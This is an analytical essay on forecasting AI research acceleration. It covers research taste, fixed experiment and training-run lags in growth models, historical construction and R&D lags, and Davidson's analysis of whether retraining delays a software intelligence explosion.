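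Throughput is only one of two factors in research effort. The other is research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them:

growth rate of software = a · taste · throughput · S^(−β)

Taste multiplies the output of the CES function, so the cap on throughput doesn't limit taste. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, and chips and coding stay fixed, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). When m is larger than β, taste alone accelerates progress until taste approaches a limit that the forecasters set separately. This happened in 38 percent of the December 2025 simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before.

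The model can produce a fast takeoff even though it treats experiments as scarce, because its multiplier for taste includes no minimum experiment time. In the running example, even a single, perfectly chosen round takes 8 weeks.

The AI Futures Project revised the model twice in 2026. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the project reported slightly earlier dates again and introduced a way to forecast the milestone from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the uplift is now 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder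 corresponds to an uplift of 20. At that rate the excess would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

The parameter changes they reported in August concern taste. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised his estimate of how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher, from 3.7 times to 4 times. The new version also simulates the training runs that put software improvements to use, which slows takeoff somewhat.

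Forecasts of takeoff speed remain much less certain than those of the first milestone. In December, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task, would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would do so within three. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model omits the automation of chip research and production, and partly because AI companies with abundant labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. Halstead made one adjustment in the opposite direction. In a quarter of his August simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches the top human experts, to allow for serial steps missing from the model.

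### Slow companies and fast companies

The thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tests the cap from a different direction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
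| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of today's AI companies | like today's AI companies after rapid hiring | the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents an AI company with 200,000 copies of an excellent AI researcher, each thinking 50 times faster than a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. Since AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, he expects a speedup of at least 10, and his best guess is 20.

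He allows for the declining value of extra staff by making the second increase in headcount much larger than the first. A 5-fold increase with λ = 0.7 and a 50-fold increase with λ = 0.3 each make progress about three times faster.

A company that spends its money well might gain less from extra labour than it would lose from a shortage. A wheat farmer, for example, would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain very little from 100 times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI research happens to be at the point where more labour would add little, since its computing power has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and researchers have remained useful throughout. He adds that aliens who thought 50 times slower than people could also ask whether extra labour would help their own AI companies. Their jump to full automation would resemble the human jump from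 SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and they would be wrong to assume they had already reached the cap.

Davidson noted, in reply to a similar example, that the aliens would have one piece of evidence about whether thinking was their bottleneck. If it were, they would have no use for more chips, because they could not write the code for the experiments their existing chips could run. Researchers at real AI companies do ask for more chips. He still thought the example was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the cap, because aliens with spare chips could at least run larger experiments or search automatically through many designs.

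The comparison leaves out the time each experiment takes. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are one calendar year in which its researchers think 50 times faster. If the table were taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single training run with 50,000 chips. In reality it would have to finish that run in a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the computation can be split across that many chips. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore the advantage AutomatedCorp would get from the longer run, along with any trouble SlowCorp would have in dividing up its own work.

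This makes the comparison fair for computing power but hides the asymmetry that follows from Amdahl's law. An 8-week experiment would feel like nearly eight years to AutomatedCorp's researchers and about a day to SlowCorp's.

Readers of the comparison also raised the near-frontier objection. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could run many more experiments near the scale of its final model if it settled for a training run of about 10^25 operations instead of the largest possible. That run would be roughly 1,000 times smaller, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. The objector found this plausible but asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which may have been too weak to show whether the methods worked.

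In the dispute over Amdahl's law and AI 2027, a critic imagined 200 activities in AI research, each taking at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI gives almost no help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, and the speedup can't exceed 100-fold. A defender of the forecast replied that the AI at that stage is by definition at least as good as the best human researcher and runs 30 times faster, so it would also do the ten hard activities 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000-fold. He accepted that limited computing power could still prevent a 1,000-fold speedup. His reply therefore answers the objection for work that consists of thinking, but not for an 8-week wait for an experiment to finish.

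### More chips, same run time

The CES function can represent this 8-week wait exactly, as long as the supply of experiments is fixed. If the supply grows, the function and the running example diverge. The table uses σ = 0.5 and gives thinking a weight of one third, the values that reproduce Amdahl's law for the running example:

| Thinking | Laboratories or chips | Speedup from the CES function | Speedup in the running example |
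|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | same | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| same | 10 times | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 14.3 | 1.49 |
| 100 times | 100 times | 100 | 1.49 |

In the function, doubling the supply of experiments doubles the cap for every σ below 1. The cap rises more slowly in the AI Futures Model because of its exponent of 0.65, but ten times the chips still raises it 4.5-fold. In the running example, however, the ten runs still take 80 weeks even with more chips.

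The CES function would be right if the 80 weeks came from a shortage of chips. Suppose a company wants to test 100 independent ideas, each with an 8-week run, and has enough chips for ten runs at a time. The tests take ten batches, or 80 weeks, and doubling the chips cuts this to 40. Once the company has enough chips to run all 100 tests at once, they take 8 weeks, and more chips help only if they can make a single run faster. The CES function has no term for this minimum time.

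Modellers can include run times without giving up scarce experiments. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a takeoff simulation, gives each of 10,000 possible experiments its own duration:

total time = experiment design + software design + programming + run time · monitoring factor + analysis

AI speeds up the design, programming and analysis of experiments, but it shortens their run time only through better monitoring. Ten research teams draw experiments from the pool, and each team can have at most three running at once. More capable teams draw several candidates and run the one with the highest expected gain relative to the working time it needs.

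With the running example's figures, a team without AI would finish an experiment every 4 weeks, because it can plan the next one while others run. With instant thinking, it would finish three every 8 weeks, a speedup of 1.5. The speedup stops there because only three experiments can run at a time, a limit that should probably rise over time, according to the draft's notes. If 30 could run at a time, the speedup would be 15, because no experiment in the pool needs another's result before it can start.

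## What a fixed lag does to accelerating growth

A growth equation can represent waiting time without simulating individual experiments by including a gestation lag between spending and when the result can be used. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, a two-year lag matters little, because the technology of two years ago was only about 6 percent behind today's. The same lag matters much more when technology doubles every few months.

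### How long research and construction take to pay off

Economists have long suspected that construction delays contribute to booms and slumps. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Prescott and Kydland (1982) modeled the postwar US economy by assuming that new productive capital takes more than one quarter to build. In *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Christiano and Todd (1996) report that the model used a four-quarter lag and that cutting it to one quarter left the simulated business cycles much the same. They found that the planning phase mattered more. In a survey published in 1960, major industrial projects took 22 months on average, including 7 months of planning at the start. Companies spend little during planning, so investment responds late to good news.

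Research has a similar lag. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated the average time between spending a dollar on research and the first revenue from it. They needed the figure to calculate how profitable research is, since a return that starts later is worth less. They used two earlier sets of data on industrial innovation, and the lags are in years:

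| Data | Until the research is complete | From then to commercial use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport, chemicals | 1.48 | 0.24 | 1.72 |
| Rapoport, machinery | 2.09 | 0.31 | 2.40 |
| Rapoport, electronics | 0.82 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Wagner, durable goods | 1.15 | 1.47 | 2.62 |
| Wagner, nondurable goods | 1.14 | 1.03 | 2.17 |

Pakes and Schankerman estimated an average lag of 1.2 to 2.5 years. This average is per dollar spent, and companies spend most of the money late in a project, so the time from the first idea to the market is more than twice as long.

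Construction times are similar or longer. *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) found that new plants take around two years to build in most industries. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) found a median of 2.5 years and a mean of 3.5 for projects in India, including steel plants, airport terminals and office buildings. One in ten took a decade or more.

### A lag slows steady growth

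*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines what such delays would do to a fully automated economy, in which machines build more machines. Without a delay, this economy grows at a constant rate G. The paper then lets investment adjust gradually, with an average delay of D years, and the growth rate becomes

g = (√(1 + 4·G·D) − 1) / (2·D)

If G is two thirds per year and D is 18 months, the growth rate falls to about 60 percent of G. A delay of three years lowers it to half of G, and a delay of ten years to about a third. The economy still grows exponentially, so even a long delay only lowers the growth rate by a constant factor.

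### A lag stops accelerating growth from diverging

The effect is different when growth feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate. In the idea production function, suppose that AI does the research and that research effort is proportional to the technology of T years ago, because each improvement takes T years to reach the AI systems that do the research:

growth rate of technology = a · (k · A(t − T))^λ · A(t)^(−β)

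Now write y = A^β and r = λ/β, and multiply both sides by β·A(t)^β. The left side becomes y′(t), the rate at which y changes. On the right, the present level of technology cancels out, which leaves

y′(t) = b · y(t − T)^r

where b = a·β·k^λ. The same equation can describe long experiments, since the results that arrive today come from work that began T years ago.

Take b = 1, r = 1.5 and y = 1 for all times up to year 0. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real technology. Without a lag, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t/2)², which reaches infinity at year 2. With a lag of one year, research effort during the first year depends only on the flat period before year 0, so y rises in a straight line from 1 to 2. During the second year, effort depends on that straight line, and y reaches 3.9. Each later year follows from the one before it in the same way:

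| Year | y without a lag | y with a one-year lag | Growth over the past year, with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | infinite | 3.9 | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | | 8.6 | 2.2-fold |
| 4 | | 23 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | | 79 | 3.4-fold |
| 6 | | 386 | 4.9-fold |

With the lag, y never becomes infinite. Technology was finite throughout the previous year, so research effort is finite throughout this one, and a finite effort produces a finite gain. This holds for any r and any constant lag, however short.

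Growth is still faster than exponential, because the yearly multiple keeps rising. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when r is above 1, the logarithm of technology eventually grows exponentially, multiplying by r in each lag of T years. The logarithm therefore doubles every T·ln 2/ln r years, or about 6.4 months with a lag of three months and an r of 1.386. A technology that had improved 100-fold would reach 10,000-fold in that time, and 100-million-fold 6.4 months later.

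The lag also makes a large difference early on. Li and colleagues start their example at a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a lag, their equation diverges after about 17 months. With a three-month lag, the same initial growth rate, and constant research effort until the first new technology arrives, technology improves only about tenfold in that time. Li and colleagues chose the parameters only to illustrate the mathematics. Their λ is 1.40, well above the limit of 1 that Jones assumed.

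Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many models exclude growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges, meaning it never reaches infinity in finite time. These models make A′ proportional to a power of A, and with that form, all growth faster than exponential diverges. Ord's more general test starts from A′ = f(A), where each small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Growth diverges only if these times add up to a finite total as A increases without limit. For A′ = A·ln A, the total is infinite. The solution is A₀^(e^t), so a technology level that starts at 2 reaches about 170 after two years and about a million after three. The delayed equation behaves much the same way in the long run.

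### The minimum lag matters, not the average

The result that growth never diverges holds only if every improvement waits the full lag. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback. In the illustration with β = 1, if a tenth of research effort benefits from each improvement at once and the rest benefits a year later, growth still diverges before year 10.

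A lag that varies around an average has a similar effect. In the model of a fully automated economy, D is an average lag, and a small part of each investment decision takes effect almost immediately. If the one-year lag in the illustration varies in this way, y reaches infinity after about five and a half years. An average lag from a survey is therefore not enough to determine whether accelerating growth would diverge, because that depends on whether some of the feedback takes effect almost immediately.

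The delayed equation also allows faster progress than a fixed sequence of experiments would, because it keeps the parallelization exponent and so puts no limit on what researchers can achieve within a single lag. In the sixth year of the illustration, technology improves almost fivefold, even though all the effort behind this relies on improvements at least a year old. In the running example of ten 8-week rounds, by contrast, extra effort during a round doesn't produce the next result any sooner.

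### When shrinking lags bring the divergence back

AI might also shorten the lags. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. He points out that a curve can become vertical only if its gradient, the rise divided by the run, grows without limit within a finite period. This can't happen if the generation time is fixed, however large each improvement is, but it can if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, even when every generation adds the same amount.

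The condition concerns the sum of the lags. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + …, or 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. The total is still finite if the lags shrink much more slowly. If each generation takes 5 percent less time than the last, the total is 20 times the first lag. But it isn't enough for the lags to approach zero. If they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the sum grows without limit, and the first thousand generations take about seven and a half years.

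If the lags cannot fall below some minimum, their sum over infinitely many generations is infinite, so growth cannot diverge in finite time. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can no longer fall. If each generation then improves technology by the same factor, growth becomes exponential at a rate set by the minimum lag. In the delayed equation, however, that factor keeps rising, so growth keeps accelerating.

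In practice, the height of the floor can matter more than its existence. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate very roughly that AI software could become 12 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before until the lag reaches its floor:

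| Shortest possible lag | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|
| No floor | 24 months |
| 1 day | 25 months |
| 1 week | 31 months |
| 3 months | 11 years |
| 12 months (the lag never shrinks) | 40 years |

A one-week floor rules out a mathematical singularity but delays the forty doublings by only seven months. A three-month floor stretches a two-year explosion to 11 years. Forecasting takeoff speed therefore requires an estimate of the floor, which a proof that growth stays finite doesn't provide.

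### Longer lags for chips

Davidson and colleagues estimate the lags in each of the three feedback loops, of which software has the shortest:

| Feedback loop | Main lag | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model, less for improvements made after training | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print a large stock | 6 orders of magnitude |
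| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

The chip technology loop contains lags of very different lengths. A factory can often start printing a new design within weeks. Making enough new chips to match the existing stock of AI chips takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year. They call this estimate rough, and it assumes that revenue tracks the number of chips.

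The printing lag also depends on how much faster the new chip is. Doubling the world's computing power takes as many new chips as already exist if they are no faster than the old ones, but only a tenth as many if they are ten times as fast. At the same rate of production, printing that tenth takes less than two months. Companies can also shorten the wait for their largest training runs by giving those runs a bigger share of the new chips.

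Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer than new designs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each improved machine must be built and installed in a factory before it can print anything. Advances in basic materials science can take longer still.

A longer lag doesn't necessarily make a loop slower in the long run, because the returns to research matter too. In the formula from Li and colleagues, the logarithm of technology doubles every T·ln 2/ln r years, where T is the lag in years and r measures the returns to research. For software, a lag of three months and Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 give a doubling time of about 11 months. For chip technology, a lag of 12 months and an r of 2 give almost the same result, 12 months. The historical record for semiconductors suggests an r of about 5, which would shorten this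 to about 5 months. But that r counts all research inputs, including equipment, and Davidson and colleagues expect a lower value when only thinking increases. Software and chips could also reach their physical limits before the long-run formula becomes accurate.

A fixed lag would slow the chip production loop most. Reaching the limit, five orders of magnitude away, takes about 17 doublings. If each generation of factories took two years to build and doubled total output, that would take about 33 years. If robots were plentiful enough for each generation to increase output tenfold, it would take ten years. Davidson and colleagues think that doubling times of days are conceivable eventually, because fruit flies can double their numbers, and with them the total computing power of their brains, in days. They add that general-purpose chips may be harder to make quickly than fly brains.

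Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, partly because its short lags let companies benefit soonest. They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology accelerates progress without more factories, so the explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and further progress depends on chips. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the lags for chips before the software gains run out.

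The rapid scenario depends on the claim that better AI shortens physical lags. Past construction times give this claim little support. The survey published in 1960 found an average of 22 months, and Koeva Brooks found about two years in 2000, despite four decades of technical progress. The comparison is loose because the samples differ and later plants may have been larger, and in the Indian data a project ten times as expensive takes about 50 percent longer.

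Companies also had less reason to hurry than they would during an intelligence explosion. Fernandes and Rigato show that companies partly choose how long construction takes. When Indian banks cut lending after audits that began in 2015, the companies most exposed to the cuts finished existing projects sooner and started fewer new ones. Building faster costs more. The Pentagon's builders worked around the clock and spent $63 million against a budget of $35 million. If an extra month of chip production became far more valuable, companies would pay to build much faster than they do now.

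How far money and AI could shorten the wait depends on which part they affect. If AI eliminated the planning phase of the average project in the 1960 survey, 15 of the 22 months would remain, a speedup of about 1.5. Any further speedup would have to come from faster construction. Wuhan built hospitals within weeks in 2020 by bringing in workers and machinery from across China, so a simple building can go up in far less than two years. But a chip factory must also wait for its printing machines, and the factories that make those machines take time to build too.

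## Training time as the fixed duration in AI research

In AI research, the closest equivalent of an 8-week cell culture is a training run, the long computation that turns data into a new model. Many algorithmic improvements help only the next model a company trains. If AI does the research, the run time becomes a lag between finding an improvement and having better AI researchers, and growth with a fixed lag never diverges. Unlike a cell culture, however, a training run can get shorter as a result of the research it delays, because better software reduces the computation a model needs.

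### How long the largest runs last

Epoch AI lists the training times of notable AI models. Six of them used more than 10^25 operations:

| Model | Published | Operations | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
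| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

All six models took about three months to train, although Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 15 days. The latest model on the list, from July 2025, is much smaller and took 133 days.

Epoch AI also fitted a trend to 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out. Their training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The very largest models fell behind that trend after GPT-4. If they had kept up, a 95-day run in March 2023 would have grown to about six months by the time Grok 3 came out.

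Very long runs also waste an opportunity. A company that needs a model by a certain date can start early with today's algorithms and chips, or start later with better ones. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length D that ends on that date delivers effective compute in proportion to

D · e^(−g·D)

which is greatest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. That makes g about 1.4 per year and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier models would reach this limit around May 2027. Companies also want to release a model before their rivals do, so 1/g is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

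The longest worthwhile training run gets shorter if AI speeds up research. If the stock of chips is fixed and software efficiency doubles every month, g is ln 2 per month and the limit is 44 days. The limit halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This assumes that a run keeps the algorithms it started with. A company that can switch to better ones midway loses less by starting early.

### The sixth doubling

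Davidson (2025) concludes in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Forethought published the analysis as a rough research note, with less confidence in the methods than usual.

Davidson starts from N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means fast acceleration. His very rough estimate of N, which leaves out retraining, is 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or above 10.

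He then splits progress into two consecutive steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. Suppose the software work takes 9 months and the training run takes 3. These illustrative numbers fit his observation that training takes about three months while companies release frontier models one to two years apart. After five doublings of software, AI does the software work twice as fast, in 4.5 months. But if the company has used all five doublings to train more capable models, the run still takes 3 months, so the whole cycle has fallen only from 12 months to 7.5.

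To halve the cycle, the company must also halve the training run, which it can do with a sixth doubling. It trains an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half the time, instead of training a more capable model with the same computation.

| Software doublings so far | Software work (months) | Training run (months) | Whole cycle (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
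| 5, all used for capability | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 6, one used for a shorter run | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 12, two used for shorter runs | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Progress still accelerates, but the pace now doubles every six doublings of software instead of every five. A company that never used a software doubling to shorten its training runs could not bring the cycle below 3 months. It would have good reason to shorten them, though, because the longest worthwhile run halves each time the pace doubles.

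One extra doubling matters little if N is 5 and a great deal if N is 1. If the first doubling would take d months at the starting pace, software becomes infinite after

N · d / ln 2

months. With d at one month, raising N from 5 to 6 lengthens the explosion from 7.2 months to 8.7, an increase of 20 percent. Raising N from 1 to 2 lengthens it from 1.4 months to 2.9, which is twice as long. Retraining adds the same 1.4 months in both cases, but the faster explosion was only 1.4 months long to begin with. Retraining therefore makes the most extreme scenarios much less extreme and leaves slower ones nearly unchanged. The median values in Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion imply an N of 20, in which case a 21st doubling would add only 5 percent.

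Davidson assumes for simplicity that the two steps happen in sequence. In practice, researchers keep improving the software while the next model trains, so the delay should be somewhat shorter.

### A sudden start with a 100-day run

Davidson also built two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without, that simulate the period after AI takes over all AI research. In both, a company has just trained the AI that can do this, using 100 days and 10^29 operations, nearly 300 times as many as Grok 3 used. Software progress is then roughly ten times faster than today. In the version with an N of 3, software would double in 35 days if the amount of thinking stayed at its first-day level.

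Without retraining, the company puts all the chips from the training run into research, and each better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. With retraining, it puts half of the chips into research and uses the other half to continue training the AI. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train it, and better algorithms increase the effective compute that each further day of training adds.

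Progress is slow at first because the new training has to add to a large total. By day 60, the algorithms are four times as efficient as on day 0, but the effective compute has grown only from 1.0 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29 operations. Sixty days on half the chips add little to 100 days on all of them. The total reaches 2.5 × 10^29 on day 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 on day 200, a 13-fold increase. (Davidson's commentary puts the increase by day 200 at 100-fold, which doesn't agree with the totals he lists.)

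He repeated the comparison with a 30-day starting run. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite:

| N | First doubling at the starting pace (months) | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day starting run | Retraining, 30-day starting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion 3 to 3.5 times as long with a 100-day starting run and 2 to 2.5 times as long with a 30-day one. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies have already shortened their training runs or can greatly improve their models without new runs. These durations represent how soon progress would reach some other limit.

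The formula N · d / ln 2 gives 8.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 months for the four rows, close to the column without retraining. The values of N match an r of 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3 with an exponent of 1 on thinking, so the spreadsheets seem to include no parallelization penalty. Leaving it out avoids counting the wait for training twice, once in the exponent and once as a run. But if Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 reflects other obstacles, such as duplicated work, the explosion would take much longer. With an r of 1.5, N would be 10 instead of 3, and software would take 17 months to diverge from the same starting pace, even without retraining.

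### Why the spreadsheets show a longer delay

When N is 3, the argument about the extra doubling implies that retraining makes the explosion a third longer, but in the spreadsheet retraining makes it three times as long. Forethought attributes the gap to a difference between the two methods in how long a training run takes when the explosion begins.

In the argument about the extra doubling, companies shorten their runs in step with the pace of progress. By the time software improves ten times faster than today, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over research suddenly, so software progress becomes ten times faster while a run still takes 100 days, almost three times as long as a doubling of software. The 30-day version falls between these two cases, and so does its delay.

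The size of the delay therefore depends on how much warning companies get. Under Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates of coding uplift, the takeover would be gradual, giving companies time to adjust. But the largest models up to early 2025 show no sign of shorter training runs. At the spreadsheet's starting pace, the longest worthwhile run is about seven weeks, so a company would probably not plan another 100-day run. However, it can't shorten the run it has just finished, and the AI it starts with was trained with all of that run's computation.

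Neither method includes a minimum length for a training run, and a minimum would change the form of the growth. In the spreadsheet, each additional day of training makes the AI more productive on that same day, so part of the feedback is immediate. That can be enough for growth that accelerates without a lag to still diverge. Davidson's result that retraining doesn't block an explosion therefore holds for training that continues from the existing model, or for runs that can shrink indefinitely.

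Davidson links to AI researcher Ege Erdil's version of the spreadsheet, in which companies must train each new model from scratch. He doesn't report its results, but a calculation with his figures shows why starting again is slower. In his spreadsheet, the AI has received 2.5 × 10^29 effective operations by day 100. Suppose that on day 60 the company instead uses the same half of its chips to train a new model from scratch, with algorithms four times as efficient as on day 0. That model needs 50 days to match the original AI and 125 days to reach 2.5 × 10^29, which it does on day 185. If each run also had to last some minimum time, software would improve ever faster but would not diverge in a finite time.

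### Whether a run can keep shrinking

Davidson assumes that companies can parallelize training enough to shorten it, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. A training run is a long series of updates to a model, each starting from the result of the last. If a 100-day run makes a million updates, each takes 8.6 seconds. To fit the run into one day, the company must make each update in 0.086 seconds or make only 10,000 updates.

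Better algorithms can shorten a training run by reducing the number of updates, even if the company adds no chips. They can also reduce the computation in each update, but then each chip has less work to do per update and spends more of its time exchanging results with other chips. At some point, reducing the computation further no longer makes updates faster.

The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 3 is encouraging, since Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation in the same three months. Some of this came from faster chips. It is also easier to spread a larger computation over more chips than to finish a computation of the same size sooner, because a larger model gives every chip enough work in each update. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires the same chips to finish smaller runs quickly, and the historical figures provide little evidence on how much training time can be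 shortened this way.

Shortening training runs would still help even if halving the run time took two doublings of efficiency instead of one. In Davidson's median case, the pace would then double every seven doublings of software, compared with every five without retraining. If runs could not shrink below some length, the cycle would approach that length.

### Improving a model without a new run

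A company can also make its AI researchers more productive without training a new model. Davidson leaves these improvements out of his delay estimates and expects that large ones could allow a very fast takeoff. His examples include better prompts, better use of tools, and software such as Auto-GPT, which runs a language model in a loop so it can work towards a goal by itself. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, lets the same chips run more copies of the model. He more tentatively includes fine-tuning, which is a form of training but starts from an existing model.

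*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which underlies the takeoff in AI 2027, relies on such methods. In its scenario, companies generally don't retrain from scratch after AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder. They sometimes distil an existing model, which means training another model on its outputs, before continuing with a new method. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Davidson's analysis for the claim that retraining probably won't decide whether an explosion happens. His spreadsheets suggest that retraining has more effect on how long an explosion takes.

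Improvements made after a model's main training may not be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's derivation of r, they supply 30 percent of the total before the final downward adjustments. If those adjustments apply evenly, these improvements contribute about 0.36 of the final value of 1.2. They would then speed up research between two training runs, but because 0.36 is below 1, each round of gains would be smaller than the last. This inference is loose, because the adjustments are partly guesses and the 0.36 may leave out some of the gains from running models more efficiently.

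### Research runs and an unfinished simulation

Most experiments in AI research are much smaller than the run that produces a new flagship model. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at an AI company, one large training run uses most of the computing power, and the research teams share the rest. Each team completes one small training run a week and tests its code on still smaller runs in between. When an idea works at small scale, the team tries it at a larger scale before it goes into the main run. They add that even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Kokotajlo and Lifland are forecasters, and they give no measurements of how long research runs take.

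If a team now finishes one run a week and still needs the same number of successive runs, it would have to finish one every 6.7 hours to progress 25 times faster, as in AI 2027, and one every 40 minutes to progress 250 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that hardware and waiting times would bring sharply diminishing returns unless AI also became much better at choosing experiments, but they expect it to.

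Their estimate for the superhuman coder accounts for waiting more directly. They guess that this AI would make coding about 100 times faster but research overall only 5 times faster, because teams would still wait for experiments and discuss what to do next. They attribute the largest part of the gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, to moving computing power between projects. A team that normally has a fifth of the chips could use all of them for a while and go about five times faster, because it would no longer leave them idle while writing code. When a team's experiments depend on one another, this works only if five times as many chips finish each run in a fifth of the time.

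Lifland had tried to simulate run times explicitly in early 2024. His program is the one in *Pseudocode for the model*, and its feedback loop works as follows:

1. The program creates a pool of 10,000 experiments and draws the times for each at random, along with the factor by which a successful result would improve the efficiency of AI algorithms.
2. A team designs and programs an experiment, waits for the run and analyses the result. The efficiency of the algorithms then rises by that experiment's factor.
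3. More efficient algorithms and additional chips both raise effective compute. A schedule that Lifland set by hand converts the increase into faster design, programming and analysis. Better monitoring also lowers a factor that multiplies each run time, so runs get shorter too.

Each experiment leaves the pool when a team uses it, and more skilled teams pick better ones, so the remaining experiments become less valuable over time. Lifland adjusted the constants until a typical simulation without automation looked reasonably realistic.

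Once thinking is instant, the pace depends on the run time and on the limit of three running experiments per team. Suppose each experiment improves efficiency by 1 percent. With the running example's figures, the ten teams complete 130 experiments a year without AI, and efficiency rises about 3.6-fold. With instant thinking and runs that still last 8 weeks, they complete 195, and efficiency rises about 7-fold. If better monitoring also halves the runs, they complete 390, and efficiency rises about 48-fold. The pace could rise further if the teams chose experiments better, but the draft's AI speedups don't include that skill. Whether automating research would bring more than a one-time increase in the pace therefore depends on how far monitoring can shorten the runs, and the draft gives no figure for that.

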